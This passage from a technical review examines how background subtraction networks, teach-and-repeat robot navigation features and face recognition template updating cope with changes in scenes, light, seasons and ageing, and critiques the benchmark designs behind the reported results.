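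Neural networks lead the CDnet leaderboard by a wide margin. *Comparative Study of Supervised Deep Learning Architectures for Background Subtraction* (2026) reviews the networks listed there and reports F-measures above 0.97 for several versions of the network FgSegNet. But CDnet has no fixed division into training and test videos, and most of these networks trained on labelled frames from the videos they were tested on. FgSegNet trained on 200 frames of each video and was scored on the rest. Another network trained on 70% of the labelled frames of all videos.

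Braham and Van Droogenbroeck (2016), in *Deep Background Subtraction with Scene-Specific Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on part of a video to compare small patches of each later frame with a single background image. Their network roughly matched the best handcrafted methods in general and clearly beat them when it could learn from the scene itself.

Tezcan, Ishwar and Konrad (2019), in *BSUV-Net*, measured how much of FgSegNet's advantage depended on training with frames from the test videos. They retrained its second version without any such frames, using 18 different splits to cover all 53 videos. Its F-measure was 0.3715, compared with 0.9847 when it was trained with them.

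The higher figure measures only how well a network can label the rest of a recording after a person has labelled 200 frames of it. This is useful for speeding up annotation, but the test has the same weakness as the random splits in the first section. The figure is also weak evidence about long deployments, since the CDnet videos last at most ten minutes. To learn whether a network trained on 200 frames from one camera stays accurate, researchers would have to test it on that camera months later.

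### Results on unseen videos

Tezcan and colleagues designed BSUV-Net to work on unseen videos without learning each background during training. For every frame, the network receives the current image, an "empty" image of the scene without moving objects, and a recent background, which is the median of the previous 100 frames. The empty image helps it detect a person who has stopped, and the recent background helps it adapt to changes in light. A second, pretrained network adds a map of how likely each pixel is to belong to a person, a vehicle or another typical moving object.

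The table compares it with three handcrafted self-updating methods, all on unseen videos. The fixed-camera column leaves out the category with panning and zooming cameras, where a separate background model for each pixel cannot work well.

| Method | All categories | Fixed cameras | Night | Moving background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSUV-Net | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.699 | 0.797 |
| SWCD (handcrafted) | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.581 | 0.865 |
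| WisenetMD (handcrafted) | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.570 | 0.838 |
| PAWCS (handcrafted) | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.415 | 0.894 |
| FgSegNet, retrained | 0.372 | 0.374 | 0.280 | 0.363 |

BSUV-Net leads the best handcrafted method by almost 0.03 over all categories, but by less than 0.01 with fixed cameras. It is far ahead on the night videos, which show traffic, where headlights change the light from one patch to the next in ways that no simple rule describes. It falls behind where trees or water keep moving, which a per-pixel model that can store several colours handles well. Tezcan and colleagues attribute this weakness to their median pictures, which blur a moving background.

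They also removed parts of BSUV-Net to measure what each contributed. With only the current frame, the network scored 0.348. Adding the two background pictures, a simple handcrafted part that draws on the scene itself, gave the largest gain, raising the score to 0.716. Adding the object maps and random changes of brightness during training brought it to 0.787. For some videos, a person had picked the frames for the empty picture. When the program used the median of the whole video instead, the score fell to 0.764, barely above SWCD. At a permanent camera, the empty picture could also go out of date. Tezcan and colleagues suggest building it from frames taken at the same time of day on several days. An operator could repeat this every week without labelling anything.

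Methods combined with a segmentation network scored highest in the same study. A handcrafted method whose background model uses the output of a segmentation network scored 0.792, slightly more than BSUV-Net alone. Correcting BSUV-Net's output with a segmentation network raised its score to 0.799.

### Networks for new scenes since 2020

Few public videos show shaking cameras, large lighting changes or objects that stop for a long time, so networks have few examples of them to learn from. *BSUV-Net 2.0* (Tezcan, Ishwar and Konrad, 2021) added artificial examples by shifting the current frame against the background pictures to imitate a shaking camera, simulating panning and zooming, and pasting in objects that had stopped. Its F-measure was about 5% higher than that of earlier methods on unseen CDnet videos, and higher by a similar amount on LASIESTA, a separate dataset that supplied no training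 videos. The network learned to handle these changes from data, but people had to think of each one and write a program to generate examples of it, so it can still fail on a change that nobody anticipated, as a handcrafted method can.

In *SeqFeedNet*, Huang and Yang describe a later network that carries features forward from earlier frames and uses no pretrained segmentation network. They report an F-measure on CDnet 3.83% higher than the best earlier network of that kind, and roughly five times the speed.

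In *Thinking from Another Side of the Box*, Lambert, Piérard and colleagues (2026) followed one column of pixels through a whole video and laid the successive columns side by side to make a picture with time along one axis. A static background becomes parallel stripes, and anything that moves interrupts them. They trained one network on these pictures and another on pictures made from rows. Averaging the two gave an F-measure of 0.937 on CDnet, but training used 200 frames from every test video.

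To check for memorisation, Lambert and colleagues trained on 52 of the 53 videos and scored 0.968 on the one left out, a motorway video. They take this as a sign that the network learned something that transfers. The evidence is weak, because the video belongs to the benchmark's easiest category, where PAWCS scores 0.940 and even the retrained FgSegNet reaches 0.693. Repeating the test for all 53 videos would be more informative. Lambert and colleagues also acknowledge that a person who stops moving no longer interrupts the stripes and merges into the background, as in the Gaussian mixture.

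Another approach models the background as whole objects. *ZBS* (2023) uses a pretrained detector zero-shot to find every object in the frame, including parked cars and benches. It then tracks each object and compares every box in the track with the track's average box. If even the least similar box overlaps the average well, the object is treated as stationary and assigned to the background. A person who walks in and then stands still should remain foreground for as long as the tracker follows them, because the track still includes the boxes from their arrival. This method avoids having to choose a learning rate, but it depends on a frozen detector, which can itself lose accuracy.

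Glacier cameras provide some evidence of how learned features cope with light and weather outside surveillance. *Revisiting Change Detection Methods for their Application to Serac Fall Time-Lapse Monitoring* (Dérédel, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed cameras that photograph seracs, the blocks of ice that break off a glacier. The program has to report sudden, lasting changes in the shape of the ice and ignore slow melting, fog and moving shadows. The standard method correlates patches of two images directly, but it cannot use many image pairs because of changes in light or fog. The dataset has 6,518 images and 1,962 annotations, and networks trained for change detection struggled with so few and such unbalanced labels. Networks already trained to find corresponding points in two photographs of the same scene were robust without any training for this task. Their advantage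 probably comes from large and varied training sets, and the case for learned features depends on having such sets.

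## Recognising a robot's route in changed light

A robot that follows a route by camera has to recognise the background, whereas the monitoring models in the earlier sections look for something in front of it. In visual teach and repeat, an operator drives the robot along a route once while its camera records. The robot then drives the route alone and works out its position by comparing each new picture with the recording. Such robots can carry goods between fixed points in a factory or patrol a site. The task is a severe test of image features because light, weather and season change while the place stays the same. In the first section's terms this is covariate shift, since the correct position for each view does not change.

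### Steering by matched points

The robot compares pictures by matching local features, as SIFT did with the turtle photographs in the first section. A keypoint is a distinctive point in a picture, and its descriptor is a list of numbers that describes the pixels around it. The program pairs each keypoint in the new picture with the keypoint in the recording whose descriptor is most similar.

Many feature matches between two images are wrong. One check compares a feature's best match with its second best and drops the match if the two are almost equally close. For SIFT features, dropping matches whose ratio of closest to second-closest distance exceeds 0.8 removes about 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. Those figures come from images with artificial rotation, scaling and noise, and the check may work less well between summer and winter.

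*Multi-Platform Teach-and-Repeat Navigation* (Truhlařík, Pivoňka and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of steering by the remaining matches. An appearance-based system subtracts the horizontal positions of the two points in each match and takes the most frequent difference. If most points lie 30 pixels further right than in the recording, the robot is facing too far left and has to steer right.

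A position-based system computes where the robot is, usually with a stereo camera. A point that shifts by d pixels between the left and right pictures lies at a depth of f · b / d, where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the lenses. With f = 500 and b = 0.24 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means a depth of 6 metres. The program then takes a few matches at random, computes the movement they imply and counts how many other matches agree. It repeats this many times and keeps the movement that the most matches agree with. Those matches are called inliers, and their number is a common measure of how reliably the robot has found its position.

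### What gradient descriptors ignore

SIFT divides the patch around a keypoint into 16 cells. In each cell it records how strongly the brightness rises in each of eight directions. It then scales the resulting vector of 128 numbers to length 1. SURF, a faster handcrafted method, uses sums of simple brightness differences.

The table uses three neighbouring pixels to show what the scaling achieves. The last column is the sum of the products of matching entries in each scaled list and the original one, so 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

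| | Pixels | Differences | Scaled to length 1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1 |
| Twice as bright, plus 5 | 25, 45, 85 | 20, 40 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1 |
| Non-linear change | 10, 40, 160 | 30, 120 | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.98 |
| Shadow halves the third pixel | 10, 20, 20 | 10, 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.45 |
| A tenth of the light, one pixel off by 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.80 |

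If every intensity I becomes a · I + b, taking differences removes b and scaling removes a, so a gradient descriptor is unchanged by any even brightening or change of contrast. The non-linear change in the third row, which squares each value and divides it by ten, alters the descriptor only slightly here. Non-linear changes tend to alter a gradient's strength more than its direction, so SIFT limits their effect further by capping every entry of the scaled list at 0.2 and scaling again.

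Shadows and darkness do more harm. The edge of a shadow creates a gradient that depends on the sun's position, so it moves within a few hours. At night the camera records so little light that an error of one grey level changes the pattern. Headlights light objects from the front instead of from above, so the bright and dark sides of a kerb or a stone can swap. The gradient then points the opposite way, and the similarity in the example becomes −1.

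Some of the effect of changed light can be corrected before matching. *Learning Matchable Image Transformations for Long-term Metric Visual Localization* (2019) converted colour pictures to grey in ways that produce more matches. One conversion uses a weighted sum of the logarithms of the colour channels. If a shadow cuts red, green and blue to a quarter of their values, all three logarithms fall by the same amount, and weights that add up to zero cancel the change. Real shadows are also bluer than sunlit ground, so the weights have to allow for that difference in colour. With plain grey pictures, an evening run and a night run were hard to match to the recording of the route. Each of the four conversions tested made this much easier, and the paper concludes that a single recording can allow nearly continuous localisation over a full day and night.

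### Trained on 2016 and 2017, driven in 2021

In *Keeping an Eye on Things*, Gridseth and Barfoot (2021) replaced SURF with learned features for matching new pictures to the recording. Their robot at the University of Toronto already had a teach-and-repeat system that coped with changing light by storing pictures from every drive, so at dusk it could match its view to a drive from an hour earlier instead of the noon recording. They wanted to use the learned features to do without these intermediate drives.

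The old system supplied the training data. In summer 2016 it had driven one path 39 times, including once an hour for 30 hours, and from January to May 2017 it had driven another path 136 times. Because it had kept track of its position throughout, Gridseth and Barfoot could take pictures of the same spot from different drives and know how far apart the robot had stood. The labels for the learned features thus came from a system built on SURF. Training worked as follows:

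1. Take a picture from each of two drives. The network divides the first into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and picks one keypoint in each. It also gives every pixel a descriptor of 496 numbers and a score s between 0 and 1 for its usefulness.
2. For each keypoint, compute a matching position in the second picture as an average of all pixel positions, weighted by how similar their descriptors are. The average changes smoothly when the network changes, which training requires.
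3. Turn both sets of points into 3D positions p and p̂ with the stereo formula, and find the rotation C and shift r that minimise Σ w · ‖C · p + r − p̂‖². The weight w is high for pairs with similar descriptors and high scores.
4. Compare the result with the known movement between the pictures, and adjust the network to reduce the error in the movement and in the positions of the points.

In August 2021 the researchers recorded a route of about 265 metres shortly after noon, then sent the robot round it 40 times between 3 a.m. and 10.30 p.m. The daytime weather was mostly sunny, and the robot used headlights in the dark. They then recorded three more routes that lay partly or wholly outside the areas in the training data. The robot needs at least six inliers to find its position in a picture. When it has fewer, it estimates its movement from one picture to the next until it can find its position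 again.

| Route | Repeats | Total distance | Failures to localise | Distance driven during failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to a training path | 40 | 10.9 km | 3 | 0.4 m |
| Partly new, 760 m | 26 | 20.6 km | 364 | 29.2 m |
| New, field | 7 | 2.2 km | 11 | 2.0 m |
| New, car park | 7 | 1.8 km | 0 | 0 m |

The robot completed all 80 repeats, 35.5 km in total, without help. On the first route it strayed from the recorded line by about 5 cm (root mean square error). Tree cover blocked precise satellite positioning on the long route, so Gridseth and Barfoot have no such figure there. Although the robot finished every repeat, it made at least one large error. At 10.20 one morning it turned too sharply in a new area and left the path by about 1.5 metres before it recovered. In the new off-road area it found fewer inliers than in the familiar area, but enough to drive. In the new paved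 area, which resembled the rest of the route, it found at least as many as in the familiar area.

They also matched SURF features on the 760-metre route, after a colour conversion of the kind described above. SURF failed at the start of 11 of the 26 repeats and produced far fewer inliers in the others. But it had to match every drive to one daytime recording. The older system used intermediate drives, and with them SURF had worked throughout the training data, from January snow to May.

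### Learning without position labels

Chen and Barfoot (2022), in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning for Long-Term Metric Visual Localization*, removed the need for known positions in training. They matched each drive to the few drives before it by comparing sequences of whole pictures, which is possible because the light changes only a little in an hour. Links between neighbouring drives form a chain that connects a noon picture to a midnight picture of the same spot. The method depends on frequent recordings of the same route from start to finish.

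The resulting network was nearly as good as the one trained with positions. Over six pairs of drives, its sideways error was 0.02 to 0.06 metres, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the network trained with positions. In July and August 2022 the robot drove 22.4 km with these features, from early morning until 10 p.m., and completed every repeat. When Chen and Barfoot replayed 14 earlier drives from the field and the car park, SURF failed to localise at the start of three.

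Learned features were not always robust to changes in light. D2-Net, a local-feature network that others had trained on different pictures, matched two night drives ten minutes apart with an error of 0.02 metres, but its error between noon and night was 0.29 metres. A version of Chen and Barfoot's network trained only on general photographs failed on two of the replayed drives.

In *What to Learn*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried turning night pictures into day pictures before matching. They used one day drive and nine night drives from the 2016 path.

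| Method | Average inliers | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| SURF | 40 | 1.52 m |
| SURF on converted pictures | 59 | 1.20 m |
| Learned features | 484 | 0.05 m |
| Learned features on pictures converted only to look like day | 364 | 1.38 m |
| Learned features and conversion trained together | 505 | 0.014 m |

A conversion that only made the night pictures look like day ones ruined the position estimate, even though 364 inliers remained. Inlier counts can therefore mislead. Chen and Barfoot relied on them for their drives because satellite positions were unavailable under the trees. The training and test pairs in the 2023 study came from the same ten drives, which probably makes the learned methods look better than they are, for the reasons given in the first section. No robot drove using the converted pictures.

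### Handcrafted features with a map that changes

Earlier comparisons favoured handcrafted features more often, partly because they tested other properties. The survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) describes an influential test of descriptors under rotation, scaling and changes of viewpoint, in which SIFT performed best. A robot that repeats a route hardly needs to handle these changes, because it passes each spot at nearly the same angle and distance. Krajník, Cristóforis and colleagues therefore compared features under changes of season and daylight in *Image features for visual teach-and-repeat navigation in changing environments* (2017). The two descriptors most robust to the seasons were one from a neural network and GRIEF, which was slightly less robust but faster to compute. GRIEF is partly handcrafted and partly learned, because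 it compares the brightness of pairs of pixels but an evolutionary algorithm chooses the pairs.

How the robot maintains its map can matter as much as the descriptor. In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2026) used SURF to find keypoints and BRIEF, another set of brightness comparisons, to describe them. The paper cites nothing later than 2019, so the experiment probably dates from around then. A robot with a searchlight drove a short loop in a Czech forest park 178 times over three months, by day and night, in weather no worse than light rain. The map consisted of 32 recorded spots, each with its own set of features.

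With its original map, the robot drove steadily until the light changed a lot, and it failed when it had to match day pictures with night ones. Replacing the whole map with the latest pictures after each drive adapts to any light but slowly shifts the route, because each new map includes the small steering error of the drive that produced it. Researchers compare this to photocopying a photocopy. If the errors are independent and typically 3 pixels, they add up to about 30 pixels after 100 drives.

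The two best methods changed the map gradually. One gave each feature a score, which rose by 1 for a correct match and fell by 1 for a wrong one. A feature with no match kept its score, so a daytime feature was not replaced merely because it was invisible at night. After each drive, the program replaced the 25 lowest-scoring of the 500 features at each spot. This map guided the robot from late afternoon into the night.

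The other method, which came first, fitted the scores with regular cycles. Suppose a feature's score averages 0.5 and swings 0.4 either way over 24 hours, peaking at noon. Its predicted score is 0.9 at noon and 0.1 at midnight, so the robot uses it by day and leaves it out at night without deleting it. This serves the same purpose as the separate day and night models at the Texas fountains. Halodová and colleagues tried many settings on the same images they used for the ranking, so the lead of the two winners may be somewhat overstated. The frozen map failed at nightfall while the robot was driving, and that result does not depend on those settings.

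### Daylight, darkness and corridors in 2025 and 2026

The newest comparisons give handcrafted features the same single recording and show how much the results then depend on the light. In 2025, Truhlařík and colleagues built a test set from 51 spots on a university campus and 31 in its corridors. At each spot they took nine pictures, moving the camera 36 cm to either side and turning it by 15 degrees in known combinations. They photographed the campus by day and again after sunset a few hours later, and matched the night pictures to the day ones. A system passed if the horizontal shift it computed was within 20 pixels of the correct shift for some point between five metres away and infinity.

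Truhlařík, Pivoňka and Přeučil (2026) added their new system, MixTaR, to the same test in *Fast and Robust Teach-and-Repeat Navigation Using MixVPR Visual Place Recognition*.

| System | What it matches | Day | Night | Corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BearNav2 | SIFT features | 99% | 33% | 81% |
| BearNav2 | Whole pictures, with a neural network | 99% | 90% | 79% |
| SSM-Nav | Learned features | 88% | 74% | 68% |
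| SSM-Nav2 | D2-Net learned features | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| MixTaR | Learned features from a place-recognition network | 100% | 99% | 85% |

By day and indoors, SIFT beats SSM-Nav, an earlier learned system, and is within four points of the best, a gap of about ten pictures in the corridors. After dark, SIFT fails on two thirds of the pictures. MixTaR's network had trained on street pictures from other places, so general training was enough for this change of light. That seems to conflict with D2-Net's poor result between noon and night in Toronto. The results probably differ partly because the Czech test accepts a wide range of shifts, whereas the Toronto test measured the position in metres.

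Better matching scores did not always lead to better driving. On an 18-metre indoor path, MixTaR strayed from the recorded line by 15.4 cm on average, SSM-Nav2 by 5.3 cm and the BearNav2 version with a neural network by 1.4 cm. BearNav2 gains precision by replaying the recorded speeds, but it has to start from the beginning of the route, while the other two can start anywhere. In dim light on a 28-metre path, MixTaR's average deviation rose from 12.2 to 21.1 cm, although the paper reports that the systems maintained their performance. Each indoor figure is an average of only two drives, and the tests included no system with handcrafted matching. MixTaR did better than SSM-Nav2 outdoors, straying by 5 cm on average against 11 cm on a 150-metre campus route, though these averages come from only seven points. MixTaR is also faster, taking about 65 milliseconds per picture against 283 for SSM-Nav2.

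For an operator, the light at the time of the repeat is therefore the first thing to consider. SIFT or SURF, which need no training, should be adequate for a robot that drives in daylight soon after the recording, or in a corridor with constant lamps. If the robot has to drive at night from a daytime recording, learned features are much safer, provided that their training included similar changes of light. If it drives the route every few hours anyway, gradual map updates can keep handcrafted features working through the evening. Even with learned features called XFeat, the *FFI-VTR* system (2025) still loses its place in extremely difficult surroundings.

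### Snow and the untested seasons

Gridseth and Barfoot tested seasonal change only on stored pictures, and planned a longer drive for later. Chen and Barfoot postponed it again the next year. The stored pictures came from drives in 2017 that Gridseth and Barfoot had kept out of training. These are the median numbers of inliers when the recording dates from 31 January:

| Date of repeat | SuperPoint | D2-Net | R2D2 | Gridseth and Barfoot |
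|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 70 | 272 | 613 | 311 |
| 14 February (bright snow) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 112 |
| 10 April | 4 | 37 | 7 | 186 |
| 3 May | 4 | 39 | 9 | 154 |

All four columns show results for learned features. R2D2 performed best two days after the recording but was almost useless after two weeks, when snow had changed the scene. The Toronto network kept a usable number of inliers throughout, but its training data came from other drives along the same path in the same months. Gridseth and Barfoot call the comparison a sanity check and say that retraining the other methods on their data would have been fairer.

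Snow also changes the shape of a place, which no descriptor can correct. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) used radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, because neither is affected by darkness or shadows. In March the robot tried to repeat a 570-metre forest route from recordings that were 4, 44 and 113 days old. Of the six attempts, only the radar drive with the four-day-old recording completed the route without help. *One year in a forest* (2026) adds that the lidar system, using the oldest recording, lost track of the robot's position in a ploughed area where snowbanks had grown up to three metres high. Deep snow also causes problems for radar because it alters the robot's tilt, which needs to match the tilt during the recording.

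None of the camera studies above had a robot drive a route in one season using only a recording from another. A useful test would record a route in November and repeat it every month until summer, trying both SURF and learned features on a frozen map and on one that changes gradually. The network that produces the learned features should be trained at a different site, so that it cannot have seen the route under snow.

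## Recognising the same faces over years

Like the robots in the previous section, a face recognition system compares each new picture with a stored one. A robot's operator can record the route again in an afternoon, but a face recognition system may have to work from a photograph that is ten or fifteen years old. In the first section's terms, ageing causes gradual covariate shift, because a person's face changes while the correct name stays the same.

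### Templates, scores and thresholds

Enrolment and recognition usually work as follows:

1. A person gives a name and stands in front of a camera. The program finds the face in the picture, straightens it and crops away the rest.
2. A neural network turns the crop into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. The system stores it under the person's name.
3. When somebody later claims that name, the system makes a template from a new picture in the same way.
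4. A second program compares the two templates and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the claim.

The operator chooses the threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above it, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The equal error rate is their value at the threshold where they are equal. When the system searches a list instead of checking one name, a miss is a failure to return someone who is on the list, and a false alarm is a name returned for someone who is not.

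The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial face recognition software on photographs that the developers cannot access. According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the software normally stays frozen from installation until the next upgrade, because training it on a customer's pictures takes expert work. The operator can still replace the stored templates.

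### How misses grow with the years

As Deb (2017), in *Face Recognition Performance*, explains, the main effect of ageing is to lower the similarity scores between pictures of the same person. A simple model shows how a steady fall in scores turns into errors. Suppose that these scores follow a bell curve whose mean lies m standard deviations above the threshold at enrolment and falls by 0.1 standard deviations a year. After t years,

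miss rate = Φ(0.1 · t − m)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The values of m below are made up for illustration.

| Years since enrolment | Miss rate, m = 3 | Miss rate, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| 4 | 0.47% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 18 | 11.5% | 0.07% |

The first system's scores fall at a constant rate, but it loses little accuracy in the early years and a lot later. The second system's scores fall just as fast, but after 18 years it still misses fewer people than the first does after four. Real systems also miss some people on the first day, because some photographs are blurred or badly lit.

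Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found the same pattern when they built a list from the earliest police photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched it with more than ten million newer photographs of the same people, taken up to 18 years later. At a threshold where 1% of searches for unlisted people raised a false alarm, misses increased progressively with time. The time between photographs raised misses considerably more than enlarging the list to 12 million people did. The most accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than moderately accurate ones made after four.

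These results do not measure ageing alone. The longest gaps start from the oldest photographs, which probably came from poorer cameras, and include only people whom the police photographed again many years later. Grother and colleagues say they did not estimate a rate of ageing, which would require following individuals over repeated photographs. Earlier researchers had far less data. According to Deb, one of the two usual datasets had 82 people, and the other had only 317 people with at least five pictures over at least five years.

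In its one-to-one test, which compares one picture with another, NIST scores police photographs taken 12 or more years apart as a separate category. According to results listed on the website of Neurotechnology, a company that sells recognition software, the best algorithm failed to match 0.19% of these pairs and the median algorithm 0.61%, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. NIST still used the category in March 2026, when Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported more than 350 algorithms in the test.

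Children and teenagers are much harder to recognise over the years than adults. *State of the Art in Biometrics* (Grother, Ngan and Watson) describes a test with 3.8 million searches against 1.6 million enrolled people, who were photographed on entering the country by air. With a 2023 algorithm, misses rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment, but they were higher for teenagers throughout. For a 2024 algorithm, the slides give miss rates after ten years of 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males. These two figures apparently refer to teenagers, since the same slide notes that males were easier to recognise at every other age. Accuracy was highest for people between 30 and 60.

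In his June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) listed long-term ageing and children among the remaining causes of error. One of his conditions for a successful search is that the stored photograph is "not more than X years old", but he did not specify X. He enrolled his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. A photograph from 2021 still put him in first place with a high score. One face is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a 17-year gap would have been a hard test for older software. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which two recent ones matched easily.

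### Updating templates without a supervisor

The safest remedy is to photograph people again at set intervals, as passport offices do. But Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, point out that users may find this intrusive, and that a beard, a suntan or new glasses can make a template unrepresentative at any time. Researchers have therefore proposed since 2005 that the system should update its own templates from the pictures it takes in normal use. The network stays frozen, and only the gallery, the set of stored templates, changes. The basic method works as follows:

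1. Enrol each person under supervision, with at least one template.
2. From this gallery, estimate an update threshold that is stricter than the threshold for accepting a person.
3. Collect the unlabelled pictures from normal use in batches.
4. Compare each picture in a batch with every template. If the nearest template is close enough to pass the update threshold, give the picture that person's name as a pseudo-label and add it to their gallery. Otherwise discard it.
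5. Repeat with the next batch.

An impostor's picture may pass step 4. Suppose that all faces lie along a line and that the update threshold is a distance of 1. Anna's template is at 0. A picture of her smiling, at 0.9, joins the gallery, followed by one of her laughing at 1.7 and one in harsh side light at 2.5, each less than 1 from the one before. Berta's pictures lie around 3.2, far from Anna's first template but only 0.7 from her latest, so one of them enters the gallery under Anna's name. Berta's pictures now closely match a stored template of "Anna", so the system accepts her easily and adds more of them. The robot that replaced its whole map after every drive accumulated errors in a similar way.

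A growing gallery makes such an entry more likely, because an impostor has to match only one of the templates. If an impostor has a 1% chance of matching each template, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching at least one of n templates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 5% with five templates and 39% with fifty. Templates of one person resemble each other, so the real increase is slower.

A stricter update threshold reduces the risk, but it also rejects pictures the update needs, the ones in which Anna has changed most. It does not keep out close relatives either. When Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka searched 1,066 times with a photograph of an enrolled person's identical twin, almost every search returned the enrolled twin first. They also warn against keeping only the picture from the latest successful login if that login could have been a false match. The police photographs do not have this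 problem when fingerprints confirm the identity, and with those photographs, a single recent one gave better accuracy than all the older ones together.

Orrù and colleagues limit the damage by keeping a small, fixed number of templates per person. After each batch, their program pools everyone's old and new templates and uses K-means to divide them into as many clusters as there are enrolled people. K-means assigns each template to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its templates and repeats. For each person, the program picks the cluster that contains most of the pictures with their name and keeps the templates closest to its centre. This would discard the picture in side light, which is far from Anna's usual appearance and close to other people's.

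The method assumes that each person has their own cluster, but Orrù and colleagues acknowledge that two people may share a cluster or one person may be spread over several. The method also has no cluster for strangers, so a stranger's picture that passes the update threshold is assigned to an enrolled person's cluster. In 2019, Orrù and colleagues knew of no real face verification system that used a self-updating algorithm, which they attributed to growing galleries and the risk of impostors.

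### The APE study

Better networks might have made such updating unnecessary. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems Still Necessary?*, tested this on daily self-portraits that 46 people had posted on YouTube. The dataset, APhotoEveryday (APE), has between 92 and 3,892 pictures per person, taken over periods ranging from less than a year to twelve years. Most show the face from the front with a controlled expression.

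The study compared three kinds of features. Two came from two versions of FaceNet, a network trained to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. One version gives 128 numbers per face and the other 512, and they had different training sets. The third came from BSIF, a handcrafted method that describes the texture of small image patches. Each person's first five pictures formed the initial gallery, and the researchers divided the rest into nine batches in order of time. They updated the gallery with one batch and tested it on the next. They set the update threshold at a false accept rate of 1%.

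The table shows equal error rates. The first column is for the first batch, and the others are averages over the later batches.

| Features | Initial gallery, first batch | No updating | All accepted pictures added | K-means, five templates per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 128 numbers | 3.51% | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers | 17.99% | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| BSIF | 19.78% | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

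With all three kinds of features, adding every accepted picture to the galleries was worse than leaving them unchanged, and the share of impostors' pictures kept growing. K-means selection cut the error by about three quarters with the better FaceNet version and by roughly half with the other two. The researchers concluded that updating is still useful with deep features.

However, the choice of features mattered more than updating. The better FaceNet model had an error of 2.54% with its original five pictures, while BSIF had 7.12% with the best updating. Learned features were not always better than handcrafted ones, because the larger FaceNet model did little better than BSIF without updating and worse with updating. The researchers suspect that its training data is the reason.

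Updating may have helped because K-means found better pictures of each person, rather than because it kept up with ageing. The first five pictures were presumably taken within days of each other and may have represented each person poorly. Without updating, the average error was lower on the later batches than on the first for all three kinds of features, whereas ageing should have raised it. Choosing five central pictures from the first batch and then freezing the gallery would separate the two effects. The study also compared K-means with a random choice among the accepted pictures, which did worse, and treated the random choice as a stand-in for a human supervisor. A real supervisor would at least reject pictures of strangers, so the study does not show that K-means outperforms one.

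The averages do not show whether the gap between frozen and updated galleries widens over the years. For the better FaceNet model, the standard deviation of the error between batches was 0.52 points without updating and 0.33 with K-means. Both are small compared with the average gap of 1.9 points, so the gap probably lasted through most of the record. The batches are also a poor measure of time, because each covers a ninth of a record, which is about 16 months if the record is twelve years long but may be a few weeks if it is short.

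The design suits a door that the same people use every day, because the pictures for each update come from the period just before the test. It provides little evidence about a border gate that a traveller passes once in eight years. At a door, each batch contains about 10 to 430 new pictures per person, compared with five old templates, so the original enrolment soon drops out of the gallery. Keeping the enrolment photographs separately would let the operator check for contamination and start again.

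Orrù and colleagues say that template updating protects privacy because the system doesn't need the original pictures. But each developer's network produces its own kind of template, so an operator who upgrades the software needs stored photographs to compute all the templates again. Upgrades can improve accuracy far more than template updating. Slides by Grother and colleagues show one company's miss rate in a search of 1.6 million people falling from 31% with its 2018 algorithm to less than 0.3% with its 2023 algorithm, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

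### What carries over to outdoor cameras

The low error rates come from pictures in which little varies except the face. Grother's 2026 talk describes a "capture envelope" within which operators can expect recognition to work. It allows the head to tilt sideways by about 8 degrees and to turn or nod by about 5. Leading algorithms often succeed well outside these limits, but accuracy can drop sharply. In the 2021 tests, even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20% on pictures from immigration kiosks where people were looking down at a screen. The rates for police photographs taken at least 12 years apart were 0.19% to 0.61%. The two tests differ in more than picture quality, but for a street camera, the angle and size of the face will probably matter more than how much it has aged.

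Poor pictures also make self-updating riskier. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size can score highly against the wrong person, and that turning the head increases both false matches and missed ones. A distant camera produces many such pictures, and some of those matched to the wrong person would pass even a strict update threshold.

The other large difference is the amount of training data. According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, early research on deep face recognition used pictures of about 10,000 people, and later developers used pictures of about ten million. The turtle study in the first section had 438 individuals and the jaguar study had 31. A wildlife project could still use the same arrangement, with a frozen network and a gallery of reference pictures that grows each season. But a person would need to confirm every new reference, because the project's network separates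 individuals much less reliably than a face network does, and each wrong picture in the gallery would lead to more being added.

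## Detecting drift without labels in a stream of chest X-rays

When a model that reads chest X-rays misses a finding, the error may go unnoticed, and the correct diagnosis can take weeks to emerge. Hospitals therefore want to detect drift before labels arrive. Chest X-rays are also a good test for drift detectors, because every image has a date and the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients at a known time, March 2020.

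### Five years of dated images

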